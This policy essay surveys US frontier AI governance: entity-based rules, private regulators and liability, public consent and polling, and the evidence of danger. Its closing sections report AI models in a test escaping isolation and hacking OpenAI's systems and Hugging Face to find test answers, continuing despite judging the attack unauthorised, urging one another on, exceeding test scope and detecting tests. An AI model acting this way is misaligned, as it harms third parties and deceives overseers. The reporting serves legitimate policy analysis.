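*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies, instead of regulating particular models or their uses. Ball's own paper explains that developers now update their models almost weekly, so it is hard to say when one model ends and the next begins. A rule for the company could also cover its security, its research practices and the models it uses only internally.

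### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the view of AI behind many proposed restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but which nobody treated as a separate species. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades, because companies must first build products around new abilities, reorganise work and satisfy existing regulations. Their forecast does not depend on any one model. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warned that readers who had come round to their view because GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood their argument.

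*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, concedes that slow adoption, which gives workers time to adjust, doesn't slow down criminals. Its argument about attacks depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For years, free automated tools have been able to find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could use them, but defenders used them too, with better access to the systems they were testing. In biology, someone planning an attack still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials whether or not the attacker used AI.

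Narayanan and Kapoor think restriction is brittle by comparison. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. They argue that AI has no equivalent and that competitors can match a frontier model within months. To keep an ability out of circulation, a government would therefore have to restrict open-weight models, then ordinary customers' access to the best closed ones, and perhaps eventually researchers' travel.

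A short delay could still help defenders. Suppose hospitals and power companies need 12 months to fix the flaws that a new model can find, and an open-weight model catches up after four months. If the developer releases its model to everyone at once, attackers have 12 months to exploit flaws that are still open. If only defenders get it at first, attackers have eight months. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time, and that restricting access may help in the short run.

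The essay probably understates how much new models differ from older tools. The older tools found flaws, but a person still had to turn a flaw into a working attack, and Mythos can do both. The essay also admits that internet worms were painful when they first arrived, with 15-year-olds bringing down major shopping sites. Derek Thompson, the journalist whose argument it answers, thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because its dangers can surprise even its developers. Society can prepare only in a general way for an attack that nobody has thought of.

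Resilience also requires governments to spend money and agencies to cooperate, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the US government is bad at this. If Congress will not pay for better defences at hospitals, rejecting restrictions on AI models leaves hospitals without either form of protection.

### Speech, power and lost benefits

A government that can approve or reject AI models can use that power to control what they write. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) warns that an American approval system could develop as China's did. China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for AI services open to the public in 2023. Regulators then began withholding approval until a model satisfied them on "core socialist values", which turned registration into licensing. In the United States, Loesel writes, officials might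 begin by asking for safeguards against cyberweapons, and a later administration might ask why a model disagrees with its policies.

China's government faced neither the First Amendment nor independent courts, so its example is better evidence of what an approval power can become than of what it would become in America. But a developer waiting for permission to earn billions of dollars has a strong reason to give in quietly to officials' demands, and then no court would review them. A law could reduce this danger by listing the grounds for refusal, ruling out opinions as a ground, and requiring officials to give their reasons in writing.

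In *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that if only the government and a few approved companies can use the best models, people who already have a great deal of power will gain more of it, out of public view. Supporters of restriction also worry about concentrated power, but their concern is the power of developers. Wider access would help with Ball's concern more than theirs, because the same few companies would still own the models.

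The benefits lost to restriction never happen, so they are harder to see and count than the harm done by a dangerous product. Nobody can name, for example, a patient whom an unreleased product would have saved. Ball adds that delays hurt developers commercially, because they earn back much of a model's cost in the first few months, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts six months, a 45-day suspension of the kind in the July FRONTIER Act would use up a quarter of it, assuming competitors keep working. A rule that delayed every developer equally would cost each of them less, but the public would still have to wait for the models.

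Lyons writes that Europe's heavy regulation of technology has delayed product launches and discouraged investment, but gives no figures. There is little evidence that AI rules in particular have had these effects. A company may launch late in Europe because of the AI Act, but also because of privacy law, competition law or a shortage of computing capacity, and a study would have to separate these causes. Most of the rules are also too new to have produced much evidence. Opponents of AI rules are right that losses can be real without being visible, but nobody can yet say how large they are.

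### One national rule

Many opponents of regulation would accept a federal law if it replaced state laws. In a Cato Institute post, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) calls a patchwork of state rules costly, confusing and self-defeating. Londono's November post, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that the president's veto makes a light-touch law the realistic option.

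President Trump's executive order of December 2025 tried to get rid of state AI laws without Congress. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, because preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, normally requires an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation. So the order set up the task force that challenges state laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws the administration considered too onerous. The task force could argue that state laws interfere with interstate commerce, but that argument has been hard to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, even though most of the farmers affected were in other states. According to the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, the White House followed the order in March 2026 with a framework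 in which it urged Congress to set a uniform national standard.

The patchwork has not burdened frontier developers much so far, because the three state laws on frontier models are similar. A developer that always meets the shortest deadline for reporting an incident meets all three. Rules for auditors could cause more trouble. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Xinhua reports that from 2029, only people on a state register may audit compliance with California law. A developer may need two auditors, or one who satisfies both states. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditing laws for a similar reason.

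It is odd for followers of Hayek to want a single national rule, because if nobody knows in advance which rules work, letting states try different ones is a way to find out. Londono's argument is stronger against state duties that actually conflict than against state laws in general.

### Ball's private regulators

Ball's 2025 scheme is meant to keep some of that experimentation without fifty sets of rules, by having private regulators compete with one another and with ordinary accident law.

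1. A legislature sets up a commission, which licenses private regulators that are competent and independent of the AI industry.
2. Each private regulator publishes its own safety and security standards.
3. A developer chooses a regulator and applies for certification, or stays out of the scheme altogether.
4. The regulator audits the developer every year and can withdraw the certificate.
5. While the certificate lasts, victims can't sue the developer in tort for harm that results from other people's misuse of its models. The protection disappears if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
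6. The commission reviews the regulators too. If it finds that one was negligent, it can revoke that regulator's licence, and every developer the regulator certified then loses its protection.

The safe harbour gives developers a reason to join. Ball thinks they deserve it anyway, because nobody can sue the phone company when a swindler uses a telephone. The paper describes a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives them human intelligence, and raises the question of whether the person who sells the water should pay for everything the drinkers ever do. These comparisons fit a chatbot better than an agent, because a telephone only carries the swindler's words, whereas an AI agent might write them, pick the victims and make the calls.

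The protection has limits, as a few cases show.

| What happens | Can victims sue a certified developer in tort? |
|---|---|
| A customer uses the model to commit fraud | No |
| The same, after the developer ignored obvious warnings | Yes, if a court finds recklessness or gross negligence |
| The model recommends a fatal dose of a painkiller | Probably, since nobody misused it |
| A model that the company is testing escapes and attacks a hospital's computers | Yes |

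In the first case, the developer loses one reason to be careful. If a customer's misuse caused the $50 billion accident in the earlier example, the $200 million precaution would save a certified developer nothing in damages, so the developer would buy it only if its regulator insisted. Ball suggests softer versions, in which the protection would end above a set amount of damage, such as $500 million, or would become a presumption of reasonable care that victims could rebut. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the cutoff must be much lower and suggests two to three times the median of the largest jury awards, or roughly $50 million to $70 million. It would also require developers to carry insurance.

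Competition between regulators could also reward the most lenient one. Ball's answer is the shared penalty in the last step. If a developer's model does great harm because its regulator was lax, that regulator's other clients also lose their protection, so careful companies should avoid lax regulators. But the commission might hesitate to impose this penalty if it would expose several of the country's largest AI companies to lawsuits at once. The LessWrong post also proposes that regulators put up capital they could lose, and publish their test methods and results. Asked for a working example of competing regulators, Ball named London's Alternative Investment Market, where each listed company hires a private adviser to vouch for it. But a lax adviser there costs investors money, which is a much smaller failure than missing a dangerous model.

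With only about five frontier developers, there may not be enough customers for a real market in private assessment. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent at this scale. Ball replies that government pay and purchasing rules would prevent them from getting the people and computing power they need. But private experts tend to come from the AI industry and may own shares in it, so Ball's paper suggests making them sell the shares or limiting how many of a regulator's staff have worked for developers. Assessors can also become dependent on developers for funding. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face hack using $400,000 of computing credits paid for by OpenAI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party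 AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

California adopted part of the idea in September 2026 with SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Neither StateScoop nor Xinhua mentions liability protection in return. OpenAI supported the law and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements.

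### How Ball's position changed

Ball has moved in the same direction. The 2025 paper proposed voluntary certification, with private regulators rather than a central government agency. By June 2026 Ball wanted Congress to turn the states' disclosure laws into federal law and outside experts to audit how developers use AI to build better AI. He suggested that the government could require the largest developers to hold a certificate, or reward those that did with a safe harbour or public contracts. Ball also criticised people in and around the Trump administration, where he had worked, for playing down catastrophic risks. He objected to the government's handling of new models that month, saying nobody knew what a developer had to do to get one released.

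In the new version, auditors would start by checking whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. Ball accepts as legitimate the criticism that companies would write the rules for their own audits. He answers that nobody else can yet write better ones, and that auditors working inside several companies would learn what good practice looks like. When he published the essay, Ball was about to join OpenAI to build a frontier policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He wrote that the views were his own.

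If the government made the certificate compulsory, it would be a licence to operate, much like the one Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed. But under Ball's version, private bodies would do the checking, and a developer rejected by one could apply to another.

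## The case for letting the public set the rules

Whoever checks frontier models, whether a private regulator, a federal agency or the developer, has to decide how much danger is acceptable. Some people think the public should make that decision, because everyone would have to live with the result. Many supporters of strict limits like this idea, and the Statement on Superintelligence makes public support a condition of developing superintelligence. But letting the public decide wouldn't necessarily lead to restriction, since the public could also choose faster AI development.

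### The argument from consent

A surgeon who thinks an operation is worth a 2% risk of death still needs the patient's permission. The surgeon knows the odds better, but the patient may die, and only the patient knows what a few more years would be worth. If a frontier model caused a catastrophe, most of the victims would never have agreed to the risk, and many would never have used AI. An old maxim of Roman law holds that what affects everyone needs everyone's approval, and political philosophers still defend versions of it.

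A developer can't accept AI's risks on the public's behalf, because it collects the profits while the public bears most of the danger. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Experts may be more trustworthy, but their expertise covers only part of the decision. Two researchers who agree that a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe can still disagree about whether a cure for cancer would justify it.

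People seem to care whether they chose a risk. In a 1969 article in *Science*, the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates and benefits of activities such as skiing with those of electricity supply. He estimated that people accept voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than those others impose on them. The figure is rough because Starr assumed that people knew and approved of the risks they lived with.

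But a right to refuse, taken literally, would stop almost everything. Suppose a town of 10,000 people has to agree unanimously to a new railway, and each resident has a 99.9% chance of saying yes. The chance that they all do is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. In 2003 the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a weaker condition, that exposing people to a risk is acceptable if the exposure belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Drivers endanger pedestrians, for example, but most pedestrians also benefit from roads. Someone still has to judge whether a system is fair and benefits everyone, and supporters of public control would leave that to a democratic vote. A person who loses the vote hasn't consented the way a patient consents to treatment, so the argument supports a fair collective decision rather than an individual right to refuse.

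Opponents of restriction can also appeal to consent. A cancer patient who would accept the risks of faster AI research has not consented to a pause. Supporters can reply that the law usually treats endangering people as worse than failing to help them, but a ban does more than fail to help, because it stops willing people from helping each other. A vote at least counts the patient's interest along with everyone else's.

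### Goals, risks and rules

Letting the public decide can mean three things. If a valley town is considering a dam, the residents might choose its purpose, such as electricity or flood control. They might decide what risk of collapse to accept. Or they might specify the thickness of the concrete, though hardly anyone would want to settle that by a vote.

For AI, the choice of goals includes whether companies should try to build superintelligence at all, and what values a chatbot should have. People need little technical knowledge to answer such questions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. About half of the ideas in the public's list matched Anthropic's own principles, and the public's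 list put more weight on objectivity and impartiality. An experimental model trained on the public's list showed less social bias than one trained on the company's, and did about as well on other tests. But Anthropic turned the votes into instructions itself and remained free to ignore the votes, and nobody asked the participants whether the company should build more powerful models.

Choosing an acceptable level of risk is harder. In the earlier licensing example, the same model passed a test that weighed benefits against harms but failed a fixed limit on the chance of catastrophe. Science can't settle which test is right, so there is a good case for asking the public. But most people have little sense of the difference between a risk of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, and testers can't yet measure risks that small. It might still be useful for the public to choose a rougher rule, such as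 counting doubtful cases against release.

Writing the rules themselves takes detailed knowledge, such as how to test for a hidden ability. The public can comment on these rules and vote out the people who approve them, but the argument from consent gives little reason for voters to draft them.

### What Americans say

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults conducted on September 24–28, 2026, by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In that survey, 64% said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and a quarter said the pace was about right. Among Democrats, 76% said it was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say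 AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports nearly the same overall figure for February, 63%, although Pew's respondents could also say they were not sure.

In general, more Americans also have a negative view of AI than a positive one. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) found this in all five of the 2026 surveys it compared, which used random samples of between 1,320 and 3,488 adults. It left out polls that anyone can sign up to take, because their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a random sample, 3% agreed.

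The size of the majority depends heavily on which answers a survey offers. Pew let people say that they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did, while 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes an October survey of 2,545 adults that offered no middle answer, in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. The questions differ in other ways, but many people who called AI good in the second survey would probably have chosen the middle answer in the first. Half of the respondents in the October survey also said AI was good for them personally, but people can find a chatbot useful and still want the government to restrain the company that makes it.

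Answers to questions about human extinction vary even more. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those asked, 38% said very concerned and 35% said somewhat. Roser takes the 73% total to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That may be true, but a person can be somewhat concerned about something very unlikely. When the October survey asked how great the risk was, 33% called it high. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. A survey in YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* asked about "a technology" without naming AI, and 41% were at least somewhat concerned that one would end the human race.

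### Polls on licensing and bans

Pollsters have also asked about particular restrictions. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* covers 1,509 adults polled in July and August 2025. Two other surveys come from organisations that favour tighter rules. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters polled on June 10–11, 2026, and the Future of Life Institute published *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*.

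| Pollster | Proposal | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Companies must meet independent safety standards, even if this slows AI | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute | No smarter-than-human AI until companies show they can control it | 82% agree |
| Verasight | A temporary pause until stronger regulations are in place | 67% favour, 16% oppose |
| Future of Life Institute | No superhuman AI before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable | 64% |
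| Quinnipiac University Poll | A choice of four speeds for powerful AI | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

The standards Quinnipiac asked about come closest to licensing, and its question is one of the fairer ones because it mentions a downside. The AI Policy Institute's respondents could only agree or disagree with a statement, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. Verasight's question opened with the words "Some experts have proposed" and gave no argument against the proposal.

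About two thirds of Americans favour a pause in AI development when asked to accept or reject one, but less than a third choose to stop when slowing down is also an option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want slower development rather than none. Supporters of a ban can therefore say that most people would accept one, but not that it is most people's first choice.

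Opinion can change quickly when people are told about downsides. In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% supported a new data centre in their area, but support fell to 23% if their energy bill would rise by $5 a month and to 12% at $50. Support for a pause might also fall if pollsters mentioned delayed medicines or a Chinese lead, though the evidence so far suggests that mentioning China would not have this effect. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

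Few people seem to want to write the rules themselves. When Gallup asked who should, 54% said the government and 53% said companies working together, while only 16% would let each company make its own. Independent safety testing by experts had the support of 72%. A 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute found that people would rather have scientific organisations and national regulators make decisions about advanced AI than the companies developing it. Yet Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters lack faith in the US government's ability to regulate AI, and 39% of AP-NORC's respondents trusted neither party to handle it well.

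None of these questions covered how large a chance of disaster people would accept, or in return for what benefits. The polls are good evidence that Americans want more caution, but much weaker evidence for any particular law.

### Elections, ballot measures and comments

The public would ordinarily act on such views by electing people who share them. But only 6% of the voters in Jain's survey put AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters expected AI to cause extinction but left it out of their top two. Even if that 6% voted on AI alone and split four to one, they would change the margin between two candidates by 3.6 percentage points. This could decide a close race, but most politicians can safely ignore it. Voters also choose candidates based on taxes, abortion and everything else, so a winning candidate can't be sure what they wanted on AI.

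A ballot measure lets people vote on one issue by itself. The United States has no national referendum, but about half the states let voters decide some laws directly. In 2020 Californians passed Proposition 24, a privacy law, with 56% of the vote. It created an agency and required it to write rules on automated decision-making, which the agency finished in 2025. Voters chose the goal and officials worked out the details, though the measure ran to more than 50 pages and few voters can have read it all.

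On the same day, Californians rejected Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with software-assisted assessments of the risk of releasing a defendant. Some opponents distrusted the algorithms and others wanted to keep cash bail, but the result doesn't show how many voters were in each group.

Whoever drafts a measure also has a great deal of influence over it. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had planned rival California initiatives on chatbots and children but merged them in January 2026, so OpenAI helped write a measure that would regulate its own products.

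After a legislature passes a law, the public can still comment on the regulations that put it into effect. American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, accept written comments from anyone and consider them before making the rule final. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. The team excluded attachments shorter than two pages and duplicates from mass campaigns, because earlier research suggested that such comments have little substance or influence. That left 2,664. Individuals had sent about 80% of the excluded short comments, so the analysis left out most of the ordinary people who took part.

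The team then used a language model to extract the evidence that each remaining comment cited. Among comments of equal length, those from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses, and those from individuals cited the fewest. Tran and colleagues found little support in the comments alone for the idea that companies were overwhelming regulators with technical information. But citation counts don't measure whom the regulators listened to. The paper mentions other research in which well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had more influence on final rules, and a study of 854 rules in which agencies responded to about two thirds of the comments they cited without changing the binding text. Commenting lets people point out mistakes and obliges officials to respond, but commenters don't get to vote on the rules.

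### Asking people after they have studied the question

Most people who answer a poll on AI have a few seconds to think. The organisers of a citizens' assembly, or a smaller citizens' jury, choose people roughly at random, pay them to hear from experts on different sides, and ask for recommendations after several days of discussion. In a deliberative poll, a similar method developed by the American political scientist James Fishkin, researchers survey participants before and after to see what changed.

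Researchers in England held two citizens' juries on AI in 2019, each with 18 people who met for five days. The jurors had to choose between an accurate system that could not explain its decisions and a less accurate one that could. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021) that the jurors preferred accuracy when the system diagnosed strokes or matched kidneys with patients. For hiring and criminal justice, they gave explanations at least as much weight. The jurors had no trouble understanding the choice, and they gave different answers for different uses, which a single poll question about "AI" would not have let them do.

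Meta paid for a much larger exercise in October 2023, which Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford helped to run. In it, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States read briefing materials, talked in small groups by video and put questions to experts. Their opinion of AI became somewhat more favourable, and by the end majorities were willing to let chatbots behave like humans and remember past conversations, as long as users knew about it. These results are relevant to chatbot design, but they are little evidence of the public's view of frontier AI as a whole, because Meta had an interest in which questions came up, and a ban on superintelligence was not among them.

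South Korea has used public deliberation to decide whether to go ahead with a dangerous technology, though it was nuclear power rather than AI. In 2017 the government suspended work on two partly built reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and asked a random group of citizens whether to finish them. The 471 who completed the process studied the arguments for about a month and ended with a three-day meeting.

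| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the reactors | 36.6% | 59.5% |
| Stop construction | 27.6% | 40.5% |
| Undecided | 35.8% | Not offered in the final vote |

Both sides gained support, but most of the undecided moved towards finishing construction. A 53% majority of the same group also recommended that the country rely less on nuclear power. The government accepted the advice and construction resumed. Deliberation evidently doesn't always lead to caution, so people who want AI restricted can't assume that an informed public would agree with them.

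### Austria's vote on a finished reactor

Austria put a similar decision to the whole electorate. By 1978 it had built its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, and the plant was ready to start. Protests had grown during construction, and the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, called a referendum that he expected to win. On November 5, 50.5% voted against opening the plant, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. The reactor never ran, and in December parliament banned nuclear power generation in Austria.

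Zwentendorf shows that voters can stop a technology even after the government, the utilities and much of industry have committed to it. It is less clear that the voters were judging nuclear safety. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave opposition supporters a reason to vote no whatever they thought of reactors. The result was so narrow that these voters may have decided it. Kreisky stayed in office and won a larger majority the following year.

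Austrians nonetheless came to support the decision, especially after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and in 1999 parliament put the ban into constitutional law. But the vote came after Austria had paid for a power station it would never use, and the utilities built a coal plant nearby to replace it. Voters who are going to refuse a technology should do so before anyone builds it, but people are most attentive when it is about to come into use. AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, so each year of delay makes a public refusal more expensive.

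### Do voters know enough?

The usual objection to public control is that most voters know very little about AI. The mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that this matters when voters are more likely to be wrong than right about a factual question. If 10,001 voters each independently have a 51% chance of answering correctly, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if that chance falls to 49%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. Voters who read the same misleading headlines are not independent, so adding more of them helps less than the formula suggests. This is a strong reason not to hold a referendum on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

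The public's lack of expertise is a weaker reason against letting it choose goals or an acceptable level of risk, since those questions have no expert answer. Most members of Congress aren't AI specialists either, and rely on advisers as a citizens' assembly would. The objection applies most to quick votes on complicated measures. The Korean exercise suggests addressing this by having a randomly chosen group study the issue first, so that everyone else can read its conclusions before voting. Oregon has done this for some ballot measures since 2010, by mailing voters a short statement from a panel of citizens.

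Another worry is that companies could use money to sway a public vote. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on a California ballot measure that let them keep treating their drivers as contractors, and won with 59% of the vote. AI companies could afford far more. A randomly chosen assembly is harder to buy, because nobody knows in advance who its members will be and they meet only briefly. But the organisers have to choose the experts and write the briefing materials, so a company that can influence them doesn't need to persuade the public. Opposing sides can reduce this danger by approving the materials together, as they did in many of Fishkin's polls.

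### People in other countries

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and an American vote to go ahead would expose everyone else to the risk. If the vote is meant to secure consent, it is hard to see why the other 96% should not vote too. Many of them would not want the United States to decide for them. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a survey of 25 countries, found that more people trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China.

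However, a worldwide vote might not produce the caution that Americans favour. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults felt positive about AI than negative. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Half of respondents across the survey's 32 countries said that products and services using AI made them nervous, compared with 62% in Britain, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. These figures concern products that people already use. Someone in Jakarta may be excited about a translation app and still oppose superintelligence, so a global poll would have to ask about superintelligence separately.

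A national vote to stop a technology can't bind other countries. Austria kept its reactor at Zwentendorf closed, but in 2000 the Czech Republic started one at Temelín, about 60 kilometres from the Austrian border. More than 900,000 Austrians signed a petition in 2002 to block Czech membership of the European Union unless the plant closed. The Czechs joined in 2004 and kept it running, so Austrians still faced the risk of an accident there.

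Supporters of public control reply that democracies handle other shared dangers by negotiating treaties, which their parliaments then approve. A large market also has some influence abroad, because companies that want to sell in Europe have to follow European rules there. The United States is in a much stronger position than Austria was, because its companies build many of the leading models and its voters could slow those companies directly. How much safer that would make people would depend on how China responded.

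## How strong the evidence of danger is

People who disagree about AI laws usually disagree first about how dangerous frontier models are and how soon the worst could happen. Someone who expects AI to speed up familiar crimes can leave most of them to courts and security staff, while someone who expects AI systems to seize power within a few years thinks both would act too late. Some of the evidence comes from real events, some only from tests, and the rest from forecasts.

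| | Has happened | Seen only in tests | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Criminals use AI to exploit known weaknesses faster | Models break into a hardened network unaided | AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Loss of control | Models left a test and hacked real companies until staff noticed | Models take forbidden actions in simulations | AI systems that nobody can stop |
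| Biological weapons | No publicly known attack that depended on AI | Models beat most experts at laboratory troubleshooting | A higher yearly chance of a man-made epidemic |

### Cyberattacks

The British government's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of these networks, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network was small and weakly defended. It had no security team defending it during the attack, and the test did not penalize models for setting off alarms.

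AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. At that price, $1 million would pay for about 6,000 attacks.

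The conditions again favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The lack of defenders is probably the most serious limitation, since 15 hours gives an alert security team time to notice an intruder. The lack of safeguards matters less to a legislator, since someone who stole the model could remove them anyway. Results are more mixed on real software and hardware. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the most difficult category.

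Actual attacks have increased later and less sharply. In September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported no comparable rise in attacks. By late November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The agency put this down largely to freely available hacking software, combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses the attackers used was new, so the extra danger falls mainly on organisations that neglect basic security.

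AI's cyber capabilities appear to be growing faster than earlier estimates suggested. AISI measures the length of cyber tasks that a model can finish 80% of the time, based on how long they take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February AISI estimated this length was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or less than threefold growth a year. The NCSC now expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, according to its *Cyber chief* (2026).

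### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and tried to cut them off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got online anyway, broke into parts of the company's research systems, and then broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained some private data. They were looking for answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack either company.

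Some of the models wrote in their reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised, but carried on. One paused over the harm it might do until another told it to go ahead. Most of them already had the correct answers but wrongly believed that the grading program would require more, so days of hacking gained them nothing. OpenAI found that earlier training had rewarded similar cheating. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed with one another during the attack.

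OpenAI took a long time to understand what was happening. One of its teams noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't realize how significant it was, and testing resumed. The models were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by July 11. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm.

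On July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its part, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill covers "loss-of-control" scenarios, in which a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend, according to Rozen's *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026).

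A kill switch would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI could already stop its models and began doing so once it understood the problem. For eight days after the models got into Hugging Face, OpenAI did not know there was anything to stop. The bill would also require companies to report incidents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* (2026). This requirement might have helped more if it had prompted someone to investigate the first unexplained internet access in May.

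Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. According to OpenAI, AISI found 19 cases in one of its own evaluations where models went beyond the scope of the test, including two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access without explicitly telling them what they must not do there.

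Sceptics can fairly say that all these models had been told to hack something, often with weakened safeguards, and that cheating on a test is far less serious than seizing power. But the July models broke rules they had recognised, and worked together in ways their developer had tried to prevent. Before 2026, people who warned about loss of control had to rely mostly on laboratory demonstrations and theory.

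### When a model suspects a test

Testers also look for such behaviour in simulations, where it can do no damage. In September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on.

A good result is harder to interpret, because the model may have detected the test. Models distinguished tests from real use more often during 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by more than 100 experts. This doesn't prove that good results are false, because a model can detect a test without changing its behaviour.

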